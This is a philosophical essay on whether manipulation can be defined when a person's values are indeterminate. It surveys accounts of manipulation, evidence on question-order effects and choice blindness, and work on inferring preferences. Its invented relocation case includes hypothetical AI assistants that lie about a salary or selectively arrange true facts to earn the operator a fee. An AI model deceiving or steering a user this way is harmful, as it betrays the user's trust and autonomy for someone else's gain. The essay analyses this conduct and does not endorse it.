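# Can AI manipulate a person whose values have no settled content?

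## What is manipulation, and what is it measured against?

Manipulation is influence on a person's mind that changes what she believes, feels, wants or does by some means other than honest argument or outright force. Flattery, guilt trips, nagging and misdirection are everyday examples. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and from coercion, which leaves her no reasonable alternative. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) dates the first English record of the word in this sense to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s.

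Much recent work on manipulation responds to online platforms and AI systems, which can try many ways of influencing people and keep the ones that succeed. Most definitions describe manipulation as moving someone away from the truth, good reasons, or what she really wants. But people also talk to AI systems about matters where they do not yet know what they want, and sometimes there may be no fact to know. Whether a system can manipulate such a person depends on what it could have moved her away from. The *baseline* is the standard we compare an influence against to decide whether it was manipulative. The *influencer* is the person or AI system that exerts the influence, and the *target* is the person whose mind or conduct it influences.

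### Irving and Tonya

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) opens with a case in which Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and will not use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty about preferring Y, warn her that her friends will scorn her, or nag her. He can also lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or tell her he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y (emotional blackmail).

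Most people would call most of these tactics manipulative, though details can change the verdict. If Y is seriously immoral, then perhaps Irving does not manipulate Tonya by making her feel guilty about it. He uses the same tactic whether or not Y is immoral, but her guilt is fitting only if Y is immoral.

The encyclopedia separates two questions about such cases. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Suppose Tonya, a terrorist in custody, has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, plays on her emotions until she tells him where it is. Many people would say that he manipulated her and was right to do so. Still, the answers to the two questions constrain each other. If someone defined manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also held that manipulation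 is always wrong, they would have to conclude that people may never influence one another except by argument, which hardly anyone believes.

When a person's values are unsettled, the first problem is how to tell whether an AI system has manipulated her. We need to answer that before asking whether the manipulation wronged her.

### Damage to reasoning

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes the dominant view of manipulation, if there is one, as requiring the influencer to bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. Taken literally, bypassing fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes viewers buy a drink without thinking. It fits none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya keeps deliberating under all of them. A looser reading, which covers any influence that is not itself a reason, is far too broad because it includes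 Cohen's examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview.

Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describe manipulation as harm to reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." Jason Hanna holds that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. In a later account, Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In Massimo Renzo's account, which is the most careful, the manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Irving's gaslighting of Tonya fits all these accounts well, because it damages the judgement she would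 use to assess her reasons.

Cohen discusses a harder case alongside Gorin's work. Jacques believes in God. He also believes that life without God would be meaningless, and that a meaningless life would give him no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, brings him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, expecting them to lead to Jacques's death, and they do. James seems to have manipulated Jacques, even though Jacques reasoned well throughout. Gorin's full definition can cover this case because it counts influence as manipulation when the influencer is not motivated by the target's reasons. But it also counts any means of influence that does not reliably track reasons as manipulation, and Cohen objects that this would include a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder.

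All these definitions measure manipulation against the target's reasons. Philosophers distinguish objective from subjective reasons and moral from prudential ones, among others. According to the encyclopedia, the definitions are difficult to evaluate because they do not make clear which kind of reason the manipulator interferes with.

Whether an influence counts as manipulation can depend on which reasons it is measured against. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill imagines an adviser who gets a president to approve an invasion by telling him, sincerely, that tough decisions will win him re-election. The adviser has given useful information if the standard is the president's prudential reasons, but has led him badly wrong if the standard is his moral reasons.

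### Trickery

Deception leads a person into a false belief. Trickery accounts extend the idea to other mental states that can go wrong. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes the manipulator as adjusting three levers in the target: belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person deliberating should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from these settings. Claudia Mills gave a similar but narrower definition, in which the manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

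Iago is the model case of a manipulator. He uses insinuations and a misplaced handkerchief to make Othello jealous of a wife who has done nothing wrong. Noggle's account also covers less dramatic cases. Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Peter has reason to feel some regret. Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her instead, which he can do without lying.

The great attraction of Noggle's account is that no method counts as manipulative in itself. If a speaker describes a famine vividly so that a listener will feel as sad as the speaker thinks the famine warrants, Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with her beliefs about her reasons is giving therapy. The same techniques would be manipulative if the influencer used them to move the listener's feelings or the patient's desires away from those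 baselines. This seems right, and it makes the choice of baseline very important, because nothing else in the account separates a counsellor from a manipulator.

Barnhill accepts the core of this account and adds self-interest to it. She supports the core with pairs of cases. In one pair, a seller who bakes cookies before an open house, so that the smell will attract offers, manipulates the buyers, but a baker who puts cookies in an open window does not manipulate passers-by. A nice smell is an acceptable motive for buying a cookie but a poor one for buying a house. The case of the president's adviser is a problem for the account. The adviser moves the president away from an ideal by stirring up a degree of self-interest that the adviser himself would recognise as excessive, yet Barnhill considers this persuasion, not manipulation.

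Barnhill cannot simply require that manipulation leave the target worse off, since a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine manipulates him for his own good. She instead requires that the target fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically against the target's self-interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances. This condition is somewhat laboured, as Barnhill more or less admits, but it shows how much can depend on the choice of baseline.

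Trickery accounts have difficulty explaining how nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail manipulate people. When Tonya gives in to Irving's twentieth request because she is tired of him, she may have no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions.

### Faulty in fact, or in the influencer's eyes?

If manipulation means pushing someone towards a faulty state of mind, we need a standard for what counts as faulty. Noggle considered using an objective standard, the target's standard, or the influencer's. He doubted that there is any objective standard for which emotions are fitting, or any procedure that determines which information is relevant to a situation. Reasonable people disagree about whether a slight calls for anger or mere annoyance. So he chose the influencer's standard. On his view, an influencer manipulates someone if he tries to move her away from what he takes to be ideal for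 her, whether or not he is right.

He also argued that lying is already judged by the speaker's own beliefs, since a liar asserts what he disbelieves, even if it happens to be true. And he argued that a norm against manipulation is little use unless people can tell when they are breaking it, which they can if their own beliefs set the standard.

On Noggle's view, people who sincerely try to move others toward what they consider ideal are not manipulating them. A racist who stirs up fears that he thinks justified is therefore not a manipulator. Noggle accepts this result, adding that such a person may well be doing something worse. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) presses the objection with two more troubling examples. In the first, a racist school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly, because he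 sincerely believes that fear and submission are ideal for her. In the second, Egon, a complete narcissist, believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. He can lie, flatter and play on emotions without moving anyone away from what he considers ideal. It is hard to accept that Egon never manipulates anyone, especially since he treats people as machines to operate, which is the image Noggle began with.

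Hanna takes the opposite view, that the state must actually be faulty. In later work, Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

The influencer's standard is even more awkward to apply to AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out messages and layouts and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes. The algorithm may have no view about anyone's ideal state of mind, and then it has nothing to be insincere about. One could attribute the manipulation to a designer's intentions or carelessness, or say that the system manipulates only in a looser sense.

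An objective standard avoids these difficulties but brings back the problem Noggle was trying to avoid. As Werner notes, an account built on norms can classify an act only if the norms are specific enough to determine what is ideal for a particular person in a particular situation.

### Pressure and mistakes

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King approached manipulation through medical consent. In one of their examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but he takes it because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms. The doctor has neither argued him into it nor forced him. On the pressure account, manipulation falls between the two, making refusal harder but not so hard that no one could reasonably refuse.

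The pressure account covers the tactics that the trickery account misses, such as nagging and emotional blackmail. It does not cover Iago, who attaches no penalty to refusal. It may also be too broad. In another of Barnhill's cases, a stranger at a clearance sale grabs the same coat as you and growls that you will be sorry if you don't let go. You don't believe he will hurt you, but you let go. This is pressure short of coercion, but Barnhill would call it intimidation, not manipulation. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

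This account's baseline is less obvious than the others. The doctor's displeasure looks like interference because the patient, left to himself, would have gone by his own view of the drug. So the account needs something like the person's considered will. Robert Goodin's definition makes this explicit by requiring that the influence go against the target's "putative will", meaning what she would have decided without it. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) classes Goodin's definition with the deception accounts.

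One account may cover both Iago and the doctor. Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) proposes that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, against her own judgement of what is best to do. Tonya still thinks Y is better but does X to get some peace. Acting akratically is a mistake, as is believing a falsehood or feeling unwarranted jealousy. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) develops this idea at book length, defining manipulation as influence that introduces a mistake into the target's mental states or processes.

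The Mistake Account is tidier than a definition that joins trickery and pressure with an "or", but it is doubtful that all manipulative pressure works through akrasia. The patient might calmly decide that a good relationship with his doctor is worth one unwanted pill. He would then be acting on his best judgement in a situation the doctor had rigged, and it is not clear what his mistake would be.

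| Account | Manipulation is | Handles well | Handles badly | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | interfering with a person's response to her reasons | gaslighting | James and Jacques | the reasons she has |
| Trickery | moving belief, desire or emotion away from its ideal | Iago | nagging | true and relevant belief, fitting emotion, desire in line with her judgement |
| Trickery with self-interest | moving them away in ways typically or probably bad for her | the president's adviser | nagging | the same ideals, plus her self-interest |
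| Pressure | making refusal costly, short of coercion | the doctor's displeasure | Iago | her considered will |
| Mistake | inducing a mistake | Iago and nagging together | the patient who gives in on reflection | whatever would have been correct: truth, fit, or her own best judgement |

Some other writers judge manipulation by whether the influence was hidden. Michael Klenk judges it by the influencer's carelessness about giving reasons, and Cohen by a cluster of features with no strict definition.

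### When the influence changes a value

Suppose Tonya is choosing between two jobs, X and Y, and Irving tells her that X pays more than it does. If she takes X, she will learn from her first payslip that he misled her. Now suppose instead that he says nothing false, but talks to her over several months until she cares much more about money and much less about free time, and she gladly takes X. Some definitions of manipulation plainly cover such changes. Alan Ware's, which Noggle reports, lists tastes, lifestyle and values among the things a manipulator may alter. But Tonya can't tell from a payslip whether Irving led her astray in this second case, because that depends on how much money and free time should matter to her.

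The baselines in the table depend on this weighting, so they cannot supply it. Truth can serve as a baseline only if there is a truth about what is worth caring about, or at least about what Tonya cares about. If her reasons for choosing a job depend on her values, they change when her values change. The same is true of emotions, since in Noggle's scheme hope and joy are appropriate when a person already wants something and believes that it is likely or true. Self-interest is an independent check only to the extent that what is good for Tonya does not depend on her values. Irving has also changed her considered judgement. She now believes that she has most reason to take job X, wants to take it, and takes it, so her desire conforms to her belief and there is no akrasia.

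Saying that Irving moved Tonya away from the right setting assumes that one existed when he began. There must have been a right way for her to weigh money against free time that did not depend on his influence, even if neither of them knew what it was. Judging by the influencer's standard requires only the weaker assumption that Irving believes some weighting is ideal for her. If he thinks that none is, he cannot be trying to lead her away from it.

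## When is there no fact about what a person values?

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, Dana lives near her parents, and a company abroad offers her a better job. She cares about both her career and living near her parents, but she has no settled ranking of the two. After discussing the choice with an AI assistant for several weeks, she firmly wants to move. Whether the assistant could have led her away from anything depends on what "no settled ranking" means. The phrase can mean at least five things, which people often confuse.

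### Five ways of being unsettled

Dana's values may simply be unknown. Perhaps her parents matter to her far more than she realises, and she would discover this within a month of leaving. In that case, there is a fact about which she values more, but nobody knows it yet. An influence can still distort values that nobody knows.

A person's values may be unstable. On Sunday evenings, after lunch with her parents, Dana wants to stay, and by Wednesday, bored at work, she wants to go. She has an answer each time, but it doesn't last. To judge whether the assistant changed what she wants, someone would have to choose which day's answer to compare against.

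Dana's values may conflict, as almost everyone's do when they have to choose between two things they want, but this does not show that she lacks a ranking. A father who misses an important meeting because his child is in hospital may regret missing it without doubting which mattered more. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which of their conflicting preferences should win, and at what cost. If Dana wants to be someone who puts family first, that may settle the conflict, although Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

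Dana may also not have formed a preference yet, because she had never thought about living abroad before the offer came. Some unformed preferences may already be determined, as when someone has never tasted an olive but has a palate that guarantees he will hate it. Others depend on how the question comes up. According to Franklin and colleagues, people who face a conflict outside their normal experience often resolve it inconsistently, depending on who they are with and how someone presents the issue.

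Finally, there may be no correct answer, because nothing about Dana, including her feelings, commitments, meta-preferences and what she would conclude if she thought for longer, ranks her career against living near her parents. There is then *no fact of the matter* about which she values more, and her values are *indeterminate*, meaning that they leave some choices open. This is the condition that threatens accounts of manipulation that require something for the influencer to distort.

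Indeterminacy differs from indifference. If Dana valued the two options exactly equally, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer the option abroad. For many people facing a choice like hers, an extra hundred euros a month would make no difference, which suggests that they don't value the options equally. This doesn't prove that they have no ranking, because they might have one but be too unsure of it for a small improvement to help them decide.

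Whether there is a fact about what Dana values is also a different question from whether there is a fact about what is valuable. Suppose a good life requires staying close to one's parents, whatever anyone thinks. Dana would then be making a mistake by leaving, even if her own values were indeterminate. Now suppose that no values are correct independently of anyone's attitudes, which is *anti-realism about value*. Dana's brother, who would not leave their parents for any salary, still has a definite ranking. So each kind of fact can exist without the other, unless what is good for a person depends entirely on what she values. In that case, if Dana's values are indeterminate, what is good for her is indeterminate too.

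### Admissible completions

A person whose values are indeterminate still has some determinate preferences. Dana would rather earn more than less for the same work, and would rather see her parents every month than once a year. An *admissible completion* is a full ranking of her options that fits everything determinate about what she values. If her values are indeterminate, there are several such rankings, and nothing about her makes one of them the right one.

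Some made-up numbers show how this works. Score each option from 0 to 10 for career and for closeness to her parents, and let *w* be the weight Dana gives to career, so that

value = *w* × career + (1 − *w*) × closeness.

Suppose Dana gives career a weight of *w* and closeness to family a weight of 1 − *w*. Moving abroad scores 8 for career and 2 for closeness, and staying scores 3 and 8. Moving is then worth 2 + 6*w* and staying is worth 8 − 5*w*, so moving is better when *w* is above about 0.55. If the facts about Dana settle only that *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6, some admissible completions of her values rank moving first and others rank staying first, so there is no fact about which she prefers. If the job abroad scored only 5 for career, moving would be better only when *w* was above 0.75, so every admissible completion would rank staying first. She would then determinately prefer to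 stay, even though her weighting was no more settled than before.

The model also shows how a gap differs from a tie, which any small improvement to one option would break. Raising the career score of the job abroad from 8 to 8.1 lowers the threshold only from about 0.545 to 0.541, so there are still completions on both sides of it.

This treatment comes from the philosophy of vagueness, where a man is definitely bald if he is bald on every admissible way of making the word precise. In both cases, the weakness is that it requires a sharp boundary between what is admissible and what isn't. It is hard to believe that anything about Dana makes 0.6 admissible and 0.61 not. But some numbers can be clearly admissible even if the boundary is unclear.

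Stuart Armstrong, who has researched how AI systems could learn human values, says in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that when people carry a concept into new circumstances, it sometimes has one natural successor and sometimes several. For example, the everyday notion of temperature has one successor in physics and another in the study of how hot or cold things feel. He also denies that there is a "true essence of human value" to be found.

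Careful reflection might reduce Dana's admissible completions to one, but she would have to decide how to reflect. Philosophers usually imagine a person reflecting with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

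### When the order of questions changes the answer

The best-known evidence that people lack settled answers comes from a survey experiment on Americans in 1948, which Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published in 1950. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) reports that 37 percent of one group agreed that Communist reporters should be allowed into the United States to send news home. In another group, which was first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73 percent agreed to let the Communist reporters in. If the two groups were otherwise alike, more than a third of Americans would have given a different answer had the questions come in the other order.

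Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, reanalysed their data. Of 174 people who heard the question about Communist reporters first, 57 percent would admit them, against 76 percent of 170 people who heard it second. (The column headings in Smith's table contradict his text, and these percentages follow the text.)

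The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. People who have just said that Russia should let American reporters in feel they ought to treat Communist reporters the same way. If so, the experiment might show only that respondents had poor access to their own values. They may have believed in equal treatment all along but not thought of it when the question about Communist reporters came first. The answers people gave after hearing both questions would then be closer to what they really valued.

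But the norm of even-handedness seems to have led some respondents to admit both groups of reporters and others to exclude both. In Smith's data, 83 percent would admit American reporters to Russia when asked about them first, but only 66 percent when asked about Communist reporters first. Some people who had just refused to admit Communist reporters then refused the Americans too. A person who cares about fairness, a free press and national security can be fair either way. If nothing else about her decides between the two policies, both are admissible completions of her values, and the order of the questions determined which one she gave. This is a natural reading of the results, but they do not establish it. Each respondent may have had a definite view of how to weigh press freedom against security that an hour's thought would have brought out but a few seconds in an interview did not.

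The order of questions can also change people's answers by changing what they take a question to mean. In a 1979 experiment, 61 percent of Americans said that a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. Only 48 percent said so if they had first been asked about abortion in cases where the baby had a strong chance of a serious defect. Perhaps they inferred that the question about the married woman excluded birth defects. If so, they would have had a fixed attitude and answered a different question. But Smith found that support also fell, from 19 to 6 percent, among the few people who opposed abortion even for birth defects, and excluding those cases should not have changed their answers.

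If missing attitudes cause order effects, then question order should sway people without fixed attitudes more. Smith looked for this in a survey that measured alienation with six statements, such as "The rich get richer and the poor get poorer." Among people who agreed with exactly three of them, 33 percent expressed a great deal of confidence in major companies when asked before the statements, but only 10 percent did when asked after. The difference was smaller in every other group. Smith suspected that many people in the middle had no real position and had answered the statements more or less at random. Yet they were no less educated than others and did not say "don't know" more often. In a similar comparison of attitudes to tax and public spending, the middle group did include more non-voters, 33 percent against 22 percent overall. Smith called his explanation "plausible, but unproven",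 which seems right.

These effects also occur outside early Cold War America. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues tested other pairs of questions, including the one on abortion, on 25,640 people in twelve countries. The effects appeared in the countries where the researchers expected them, and were about as strong among educated people as among others.

Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* why it is difficult to design a survey that shows whether each respondent had a true answer. Researchers can, at least in principle, check what someone says about his hourly pay against another source, but no such source exists for whether it is a good idea for older people to live with their grown children. They can compare different versions of the question, but when the answers differ, they usually can't tell which version is best. Still, a question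 can have an answer that nobody can check. Kalton and Schuman, for example, count reports of past private behaviour as factual even when no record of it exists.

Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion from the reporters experiment in his post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. He allows that some Americans had firm views about press freedom or national security, but suggests that most had "soft versions" of both, and that the question asked first brought out one of them. He compares asking for their real values to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup. One reader replied that this question has a straightforward answer. The reader has a point, since football officials' decisions stand even if a player scored with his hand, but no official decides which of a respondent's two answers stands. Still, Armstrong is too quick to infer underdefined values from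 answers that depend on question order, because people with definite values but poor access to them could have produced the same percentages.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly change a person's answer and then ask her to explain it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral principles and current moral issues. While the participants turned the pages, a hidden slip of paper reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 percent of the participants accepted at least one reversal. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes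 earlier.

Hall and colleagues used a similar trick on voters during a Swedish general election, in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013). They changed people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions so that the answers favoured the other side. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, and afterwards as many as 48 percent were willing to consider switching coalitions. Polls at the time suggested that at most 10 percent of voters were open to switching.

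These results are more troubling than the order effects because the participants had nothing new to consider, only a false record of their own opinion. If they had held a definite view and had easy access to it, the record should have looked wrong. But failing to notice a change doesn't show that someone has no view. Some participants may have read carelessly, trusted their handwriting more than their memory, or felt awkward about contradicting the experimenter. Participants also noticed some of the reversals, so at least some of them had something to compare the record with.

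*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg and colleagues, 2018), a later experiment, found that the shifts were still present a week later, and were larger if participants had argued for the answer they never gave. So a preference someone just acquired by accident can last, and she can have reasons for it. We therefore can't tell from how firmly Dana wants to move, or how good her reasons are, whether she had a ranking before she talked to the assistant.

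### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists call a preference *constructed* if a person forms it while answering or discussing a question, rather than reporting one they already had. In a classic 1971 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. They asked people which bet they would rather play and, separately, what price they would put on each. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the large-prize bet in every pair where they had chosen the other bet. Choosing and pricing are both ordinary ways to find out what someone wants, but in these pairs they produced opposite rankings.

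One could still argue that there was a fact about what the person preferred, and that one of the methods measured it wrongly. People setting a price may start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. Their choices would then show what they prefer, and their prices would be mistaken. But this argument needs a reason to trust choices over prices, and the reversals alone don't provide one.

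Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found a more selective kind of construction. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), students considered whether they would buy various goods for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers offered between 57 and 107 percent more than the others, yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. They probably did prefer the better wine, but it is hard to believe that each had a true maximum price that more careful introspection would have uncovered. The size of the effect is in doubt because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects when they repeated the procedure with ordinary goods in 2012.

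If the wine case is typical, indeterminacy is mostly limited to particular comparisons. People have definite rankings over many things but no definite rate at which they would trade some of them for others, as with Dana in the relocation example.

### What behaviour leaves open

Inferring what people value from what they do, rather than from what they say, requires further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is true even for an observer who knows exactly how a person would act in every situation.

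They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function scores every action in every situation and represents what she values. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. Her policy, π, is her full pattern of behaviour, and a planner and reward function are compatible with it if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find *R*.

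Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. For example, if Dana telephones her parents every evening, her behavior is consistent with loving them and acting sensibly, but also with detesting them and being very bad at avoiding them.

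The obvious answer is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. They describe three degenerate decompositions, all of which fit the behaviour perfectly:

- Dana values nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- Dana is perfectly rational, and values each thing she does simply because it is what she does.
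- Dana is perfectly anti-rational. Whatever she does is what she values least, and she always chooses it.

A short program can build each of these from her policy, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. A believable account of Dana must also specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the account longer, though they offer this only as a conjecture. They also show that reversing both parts of a believable account, so that she values the opposite and plans in the opposite way, gives the same behaviour at almost the same length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a daughter who loves her parents from one who hates them and always acts against her own wishes. These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the believable account is very short.

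They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that she can't derive these from observation alone. People already share many such assumptions; otherwise they would agree less often about what others want.

This result is about what behaviour can reveal, and it doesn't follow that a person has no definite values. Armstrong and Mindermann's abstract refers to a "true decomposition" that simplicity fails to pick out. Their theorem also applies to everyone, including Dana's brother, who would refuse any job to stay near his parents. If it showed that Dana has no definite values, it would show that nobody does. It also considers only behaviour. An anti-rational Dana would presumably have to work out what she wanted in order to avoid it, so her brain would work differently from a loving daughter's, even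 if the two always acted the same way.

Someone who thinks Dana's values are indeterminate can reply that facts about her brain need interpreting too. Suppose she would be badly homesick for her first six months abroad. One observer takes this as a sign of how much she values her parents, while another sees temporary distress that she is biased to give too much weight. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person over time. If both observers' assumptions are reasonable and nothing about Dana favours either, there may be no fact about what her homesickness shows about her values.

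Even then, the gap is much narrower than we might conclude from the theorem. If anything about Dana is determinate, it is that she loves her parents, so a ranking on which she wants to be rid of them is not an admissible completion, no matter how well it fits her behaviour.

### Three versions of Dana's conversation

None of this evidence proves that any particular person lacks a ranking. But the relocation example is invented, so we can stipulate that Dana lacks one before she talks to the assistant. Some admissible completions of her values rank moving first, others rank staying first, and there is no fact about which she prefers. After the conversation, she firmly wants to move. The conversation goes differently in each variant of the example.

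In variant 1, the assistant lies about the salary. It tells Dana that the job pays much more than it does.

In variant 2, everything the assistant tells her is true. But its operator, the company that runs it, earns a fee for every customer who moves, and the assistant chooses and orders what it says to get her to move. It might begin with the job, dwell on how cheap the flights home are, and bring up her father's age only after she has started looking at flats.

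In variant 3, Dana reads the same text as in variant 2, but it comes from an assistant that is indifferent to what she chooses. Any difference between the two variants must therefore lie in why the assistant produced the text.

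## Why might the concept of manipulation collapse without such facts?

Many people would say that the assistant manipulates Dana in variant 2, where it steers her towards moving for the sake of a fee. But if manipulating someone means leading her away from what she values, and there was no fact about which option she preferred, it is hard to see how the assistant could have done it. We can turn this difficulty into a general argument:

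1. An influence manipulates someone only if it moves her away from a baseline.
2. When an influence changes what she values, the baseline is what she already valued.
3. On some matters, what she values is indeterminate.
4. So on those matters, there is no baseline for an influence to move her away from.
5. So on those matters, either nothing manipulates her or everything that changes her values does.

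Someone who insists on a baseline could use Dana's unsettled state, but then anything that settles the question moves her away from it. The assistant would be manipulating her, but so would a friend who describes his own years abroad, or a good novel. With or without this baseline, the word "manipulation" is no longer much use, since it applies either to both the assistant that earns a fee and the one that doesn't, or to neither.

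The argument does not affect variant 1. The lie about the salary gives Dana a false belief, and the baseline for a belief is the truth, whatever she values.

Premise 2 has considerable support. Truth and fitting emotion could not determine how much Tonya should care about money, so her own values seem to be the only standard left to compare her with. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), much AI safety research treats people's preferences as a target for a system to infer and satisfy. But if people construct their preferences partly in conversation with the system, satisfying those preferences doesn't show that it respected them, because it may have shaped what they wanted. An assistant that books Dana's flight gives her what she wants in all three variants.

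The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with honest and rational arguments that lead people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Dana endorses moving in both variant 2 and variant 3. If an endorsement is authentic when it fits the values a person already had, there is no fact about whether hers is authentic.

Anyone who still thinks the assistant manipulates Dana in variant 2 must reject part of the argument. They could appeal to *idealised reflection*, philosophers' term for an imagined process of thinking under perfect conditions. If Dana would reach a single answer that way, perhaps that answer is what she values.

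| Proposal | Premise it denies | What it offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare her with what she would have wanted without the influence | 2 | her values as they would otherwise have developed |
| Compare her with what she would conclude under idealised reflection | 3 | a fact about her values that ordinary reflection misses |
| Ask whether she approves of the change | 2 | her own verdict, before or after |
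| Look at how the influence works, or at how the influencer ought to treat her | 1 | a standard for conduct, which can be broken without moving her away from anything |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) denies premise 1 in this way. It defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, for example by exploiting someone's biases to bypass their informed reasoning. In principle, an evaluator could look for this in a conversation without knowing what the person values.

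Anti-realism about value does not avoid the problem. It may seem to make the problem worse by extending premise 3 to everyone, but whether it does is a separate question.

### Several baselines instead of one

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone. If Dana's values are indeterminate, she has no single baseline, but her values still have a set of admissible completions, and an influence might lead her away from all of them.

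To make this exact, take the weight that Dana gives to her career. If someone made her choose today, she would have to act on some weight. Call this her working weight, and suppose it is 0.5. It is only the weight she would happen to use, and nothing about her makes it the right one. Let *b* be a possible baseline weight, and let *B* be the set of all the admissible ones before the influence begins. An influence that moves her working weight from *w*₀ to *w*₁ distorts her values relative to *b* if

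|*w*₁ − *b*| > |*w*₀ − *b*|,

which means that it leaves her further from *b* than she was before. It *determinately* distorts them if this holds for every *b* in *B*.

Suppose one assistant moves Dana's working weight from 0.5 to 0.55 and another moves it from 0.5 to 0.9. The smaller change takes her further from every baseline below the halfway point, 0.525, and closer to every baseline above it. The larger change does the same around its halfway point, 0.7.

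| Change in working weight | If *B* runs from 0.4 to 0.6 | If *B* runs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.55 | no fact: a distortion only if *b* is below 0.525 | no fact: a distortion only if *b* is below 0.525 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | determinate distortion: every *b* is below 0.7 | no fact: a distortion only if *b* is below 0.7 |

So when *B* is narrow, someone who talks Dana into caring about almost nothing except her career has distorted her values, even though she never had a settled ranking. A friend who then talked her back down to 0.6 would determinately improve matters, because he would bring her closer to every admissible baseline. Premise 4 is true only of someone for whom any weight would be admissible, so it is false of anyone whose *B* is narrow.

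An influence that ends inside *B* is never a determinate distortion, because the weight it ends on is itself an admissible baseline. But an influence that starts inside *B* is never determinately harmless, because Dana has moved away from the starting weight, which is also an admissible baseline. If an influence must count as a distortion on every admissible baseline to be manipulative, there is no manipulation inside *B*, but if one baseline is enough, every change that starts there is manipulative. These two results explain the two halves of the argument's conclusion. They hold on any sensible measure of distance, although the thresholds of 0.525 and 0.7 depend on measuring it by subtraction.

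If *B* covers the whole range, every change starts and ends inside it, and the concept of manipulation collapses completely. This is probably rare, since even Dana has some fixed points, such as her love for her parents.

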